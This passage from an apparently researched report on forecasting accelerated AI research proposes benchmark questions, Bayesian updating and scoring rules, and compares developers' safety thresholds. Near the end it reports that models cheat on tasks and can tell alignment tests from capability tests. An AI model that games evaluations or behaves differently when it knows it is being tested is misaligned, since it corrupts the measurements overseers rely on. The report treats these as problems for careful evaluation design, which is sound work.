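Even a clear result, such as an index gaining 29 points in 2027, would not show whether the pace doubled once and then stayed constant or was still increasing. To tell, an observer would have to compare the gains in the two halves of the year, and that comparison is noisier than the total.

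### Six proposed questions

An index alone can't test a claim about nearly all cognitive work, so a forecaster needs several kinds of evidence. The six questions below are new to this report. "Fast rise" means that the pace of progress has already doubled and keeps increasing through 2027. "Continued trend" means that the public frontier gains about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and that time horizons double about every four months.

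| Date in 2027 | Question | Fast rise predicts | Continued trend predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | On how many of Epoch AI's 11 tasks from its own work does a public model meet the employee standard? | Four or more | Three or fewer |
| 30 June | How far has the best public ECI score risen since 31 December 2026? | 11 points or more | Less than 11 points |
| 30 June | In a randomized trial at a leading developer, how much more research do staff complete with the newest AI than with AI from December 2025? | At least five times as much | Less than five times as much |
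| 31 December | How often does a public model succeed at software projects that took professionals about three working months? | 80% or more | About 50 to 60% |
| 31 December | Does an AI system pass the test on 600 new tasks from 30 occupations? | Yes | No, because several occupations stay below 70% |
| 31 December | What share of a leading developer's research projects run from idea to analysis without a human decision? | At least half | Less than a tenth |

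The March question is a quick check on judgment and practical work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November, so a few passes would be consistent with the old trend. Epoch AI should keep the tasks and graders the same and count any task it has since automated as a pass.

Both scores in the index question must come from the same fit. The 11-point threshold is halfway between the two six-month predictions. Repeating the question on 31 December with a 22-point threshold would give a much more reliable answer.

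The trial would measure labor uplift directly by randomly giving staff or teams either the newest internal AI or the older tools. Reviewers would then judge the value of their results without knowing which tools they had used. Comparing against older AI instead of no AI should make recruitment easier, since people who rely on AI have been reluctant to work without it. Both groups would need the same computing power for experiments, so that the result doesn't mix the effect of better AI with the effect of more experiments.

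A trial like this would be much better evidence than the amount of merged code. Kwa (2026) used that measure to infer that Anthropic's researchers were more than twice as productive, but other METR staff disagree with that conclusion.

The prediction for long projects is based on METR's 80% time horizon, which was 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 to 129 days, it will reach roughly 90 to 170 hours by the end of 2027. If the doubling time falls to two months from January 2027, it will reach roughly 800 to 1,100 hours by the same date. With a success curve as flat as Mythos Preview's, the success rate on projects of three working months (about 500 hours) would be about 50 to 60% on the current trend and 87% in the faster case.

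Using such long projects as tests is expensive. Having three professionals attempt each of 50 projects would mean paying for 75,000 hours of work, or around 37 years of one person working full-time. It would be cheaper to use projects that clients have already paid for, as long as the hours were recorded and the work has never been public.

The question about 30 occupations most closely matches the definition of near-universal task ability. A high average alone would not distinguish the two views, because a rough extrapolation of AI's success at freelance projects already reaches 90% in October 2027. The hardest requirements to meet are the minimum for each occupation and the comparison with the top tenth of professionals.

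The last question needs a strict definition of research done without humans. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, but people may still choose the questions or approve the next step. A project should count only if AI made every decision, from choosing the question to interpreting the result. An outside reviewer should weight projects by the computing power they used, so that thousands of trivial experiments could not produce a high percentage.

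### Updating on the answers

A result is useful evidence if its probability is very different in a fast rise than on a continued trend. Suppose someone gives a fast rise a 20% chance. They think an AI system has a 60% chance of passing the occupations test in a fast rise and a 10% chance on a continued trend. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 20 have a fast rise, and AI passes in 12 of them. The other 80 follow the trend, and AI passes in 8. AI therefore passes in 20 futures, 12 of which have a fast rise, so a pass would raise the probability of a fast rise to 60%. AI fails in the other 80, 8 of which have a fast rise, so a failure would lower the probability to 10%.

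The same calculation works for the other questions. The probabilities below are rough judgments, and readers who disagree can substitute their own:

| Result | Chance in a fast rise | Chance on a continued trend | 20% becomes, if it happens | 20% becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more of Epoch AI's tasks | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% |
| ECI up at least 11 points by June | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
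| Fivefold gain in the research trial | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 80% success at three-month projects | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Passing the test of 30 occupations | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Half of research projects without humans | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

No single result would settle the matter. Two positive results would be stronger evidence, but only if they are at least partly independent. Someone at 60% after the occupations test should move to 90% after a second, independent result that is equally strong evidence, but stay at 60% if the second result was bound to follow from the first. Success at long software projects and a rise in the ECI both depend heavily on programming ability, so treating them as independent would count some of the evidence twice.

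The table also shows why forecasters should write down their probabilities before the results arrive. Otherwise the results may not change anyone's mind, because a doubter may say that a good result fits the trend, and a believer can explain a poor one as a temporary delay. Either explanation may be right.

### Scoring the forecasters

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. A rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

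Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance. Stating 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24, while exaggerating to 90% gives a worse score of 0.33. If the score used the absolute difference instead of its square, stating 60% would give 0.48 and stating 100% would give 0.40, so the forecaster would expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The logarithmic score is therefore better suited to unlikely but important events, such as a very fast rise. With only six questions, though, a forecaster could easily get the best score by luck under either rule.

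### Developers' thresholds for accelerated research

Three leading developers have published their own definitions of a dangerous acceleration. Each company has one threshold for faster progress and another for AI that can replace researchers:

| Developer | Threshold for faster progress | Threshold for automation | Is a doubled pace enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the fastest pace it sustained without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Yes, if AI is a plausible cause |
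| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of a model | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A "superhuman research-scientist" | No |

Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed, but the company has changed it repeatedly. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added, in the version effective from July, a comparison with the fastest earlier pace over at least three model generations.

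The July version also excludes a case that the earlier wording could have covered, in which progress would have slowed sharply without AI but AI keeps it at the old rate. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, even though AI's contribution would be large, because the overall pace would not increase. The company writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A forecaster who bet in March on whether Anthropic would cross it by December would have seen the rules change twice, so a question about a company's threshold should specify the version.

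Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no number for what counts as a substantial acceleration. The company may use its own record of speeding up research as evidence, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up research than it does. That is reasonable for an internal warning system, but it gives outsiders nothing to check. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

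OpenAI has a similar weakness. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached even the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside groups tested the earlier GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement.

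*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a common test for all three companies. A company crosses the threshold if its progress is at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI, but it also matches Anthropic's doubling in one respect. Doubling the pace for a year adds 12 months of progress, and so does making 15 months of progress in three months.

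The test compares a company's newest record-setting model with one at least three months older:

pace ratio = (gain in score ÷ years between the models) ÷ earlier gain per year

Anterola and colleagues applied it to Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 was only two months older, so they measured from Claude Opus 4.5. By their reading of Anthropic's chart, the score rose 16 points in 134 days, or 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.7. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.3, and both ratios are well below 5.

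They also require a fixed period for measuring the earlier trend. If that period moved forward with time, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach the threshold, however fast progress became.

A fivefold pace is a more practical forecasting question than a doubled one because a single quarter could show whether a company had reached it. The index would gain about 20 points in that quarter, compared with 4 at the baseline pace, and a gain of 20 is far larger than the uncertainty in the scores. But the test would give little warning. METR's fitted pace for Anthropic is only about 1.8 times the baseline that Anterola and colleagues used, so progress could speed up a great deal more before their test detected anything.

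### Other ways to track automated research

Index scores cannot show why progress has sped up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how much research AI does, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee it. Several would help to answer the proposed questions on labor uplift and research without humans:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Main problem |
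|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | It falls faster than before | Companies may have to train extra models to measure it |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone, and people with AI | AI alone does best | Skilled participants are expensive and differ from trial to trial |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | People spend less time on work AI can do | Privacy |
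| Share of research spending that goes to computing power | It rises | Buying more chips also raises it |
| Number of researchers | It falls | A company may hire more people if AI makes each one more valuable |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | It grows | Permission to act doesn't show how often AI acts |

The first metric tracks the feedback loop most closely. If AI is speeding up improvements in algorithms, companies should need less and less computing power to reach the same score. The metric also separates the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, which a capability index combines.

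Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics, since each can mislead alone. If a company spends more on computing power while its researchers work as before, the company may just be building data centers. If its researchers also stop writing code and running experiments, automation becomes a much more likely explanation.

Many of these numbers are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. Industry totals would be of limited use for a question about one company, because they could hide a large change at the leading company.

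### How good questions go wrong

Even a carefully worded question can fail to give a useful answer, often because the benchmark saturates before the resolution date, which would hide even a fast rise. The resolution criteria should name a harder replacement and a rule for when to switch. For an index, the choice of new benchmarks can affect the measured pace of progress, so whoever maintains it should publish results with and without them.

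Saturation can also weaken evidence without anyone noticing. Suppose a test is so limited that a fast rise would produce a positive result only 20% of the time instead of 60%, while the old trend would still produce one 10% of the time. A positive result would then raise someone's probability of a fast rise from 20% to only 33%, instead of 60%, and a negative result would lower it only to 18%.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which METR thought might have distorted its comparison of Anthropic with other companies. The proposed occupations test therefore uses new tasks. Writers should finish the tasks only after developers have submitted their models, and testers should use each task only once. Testers also have to keep the tasks from the developers, which may be difficult if running a model means sending the task to its developer's servers.

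Models can cheat even on tasks they have never seen. METR's estimated time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol changed about 24-fold depending on how cheating was scored, enough to reverse the answer to most questions about long tasks. A forecast's criteria should count cheating as failure and require people to inspect a sample of successes. If undetected cheating raised the chance of a positive result from 10% to 25% when the old trend continued, a positive result would raise someone's probability of a jump from 20% to only about 38%.

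Some models can also tell what kind of test they are taking. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real work, which is one reason to include ordinary paid projects.

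Cost limits are also hard to apply, because an AI system may do better the more its user spends. The Decoder reports that METR has introduced an "expenditure horizon" to estimate when AI agents become more expensive than people. A forecast question should set the budget for each task before testing begins and count the cost of failed attempts toward it. Otherwise a developer could run a model a hundred times and submit only the best result.

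Late disclosure matters most for forecasts with short deadlines. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. An internal model that staff start using just after the date a report covers could therefore go unreported for seven months. If Anthropic decides that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when the company decides this.

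In its latest review, published on 5 November, METR gave its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. A three-month question about those models would have closed before the answer appeared. Questions about internal models should therefore have one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence.

A company could also delay a release to keep its measured pace below a threshold. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, and they note that this may require outside audits.

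Redacted evidence, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, is the hardest of these problems to fix by rewording the forecast question. Such a question can still be resolved if an outside reviewer with full access to the evidence agrees beforehand to answer yes or no to its exact wording. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would know what the answer meant.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so disputing that decision does not trigger the requirement. The trust that helps govern the company can also request a review.

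If a developer refuses access, the question should resolve as "unknown" rather than "no". Otherwise a company could make a fast rise look less likely by keeping its results secret. Dropping every unknown answer creates a different bias, because the companies making the fastest progress may have the most reason to refuse. Forecasters can reduce this bias by also predicting whether each developer will allow the measurement.
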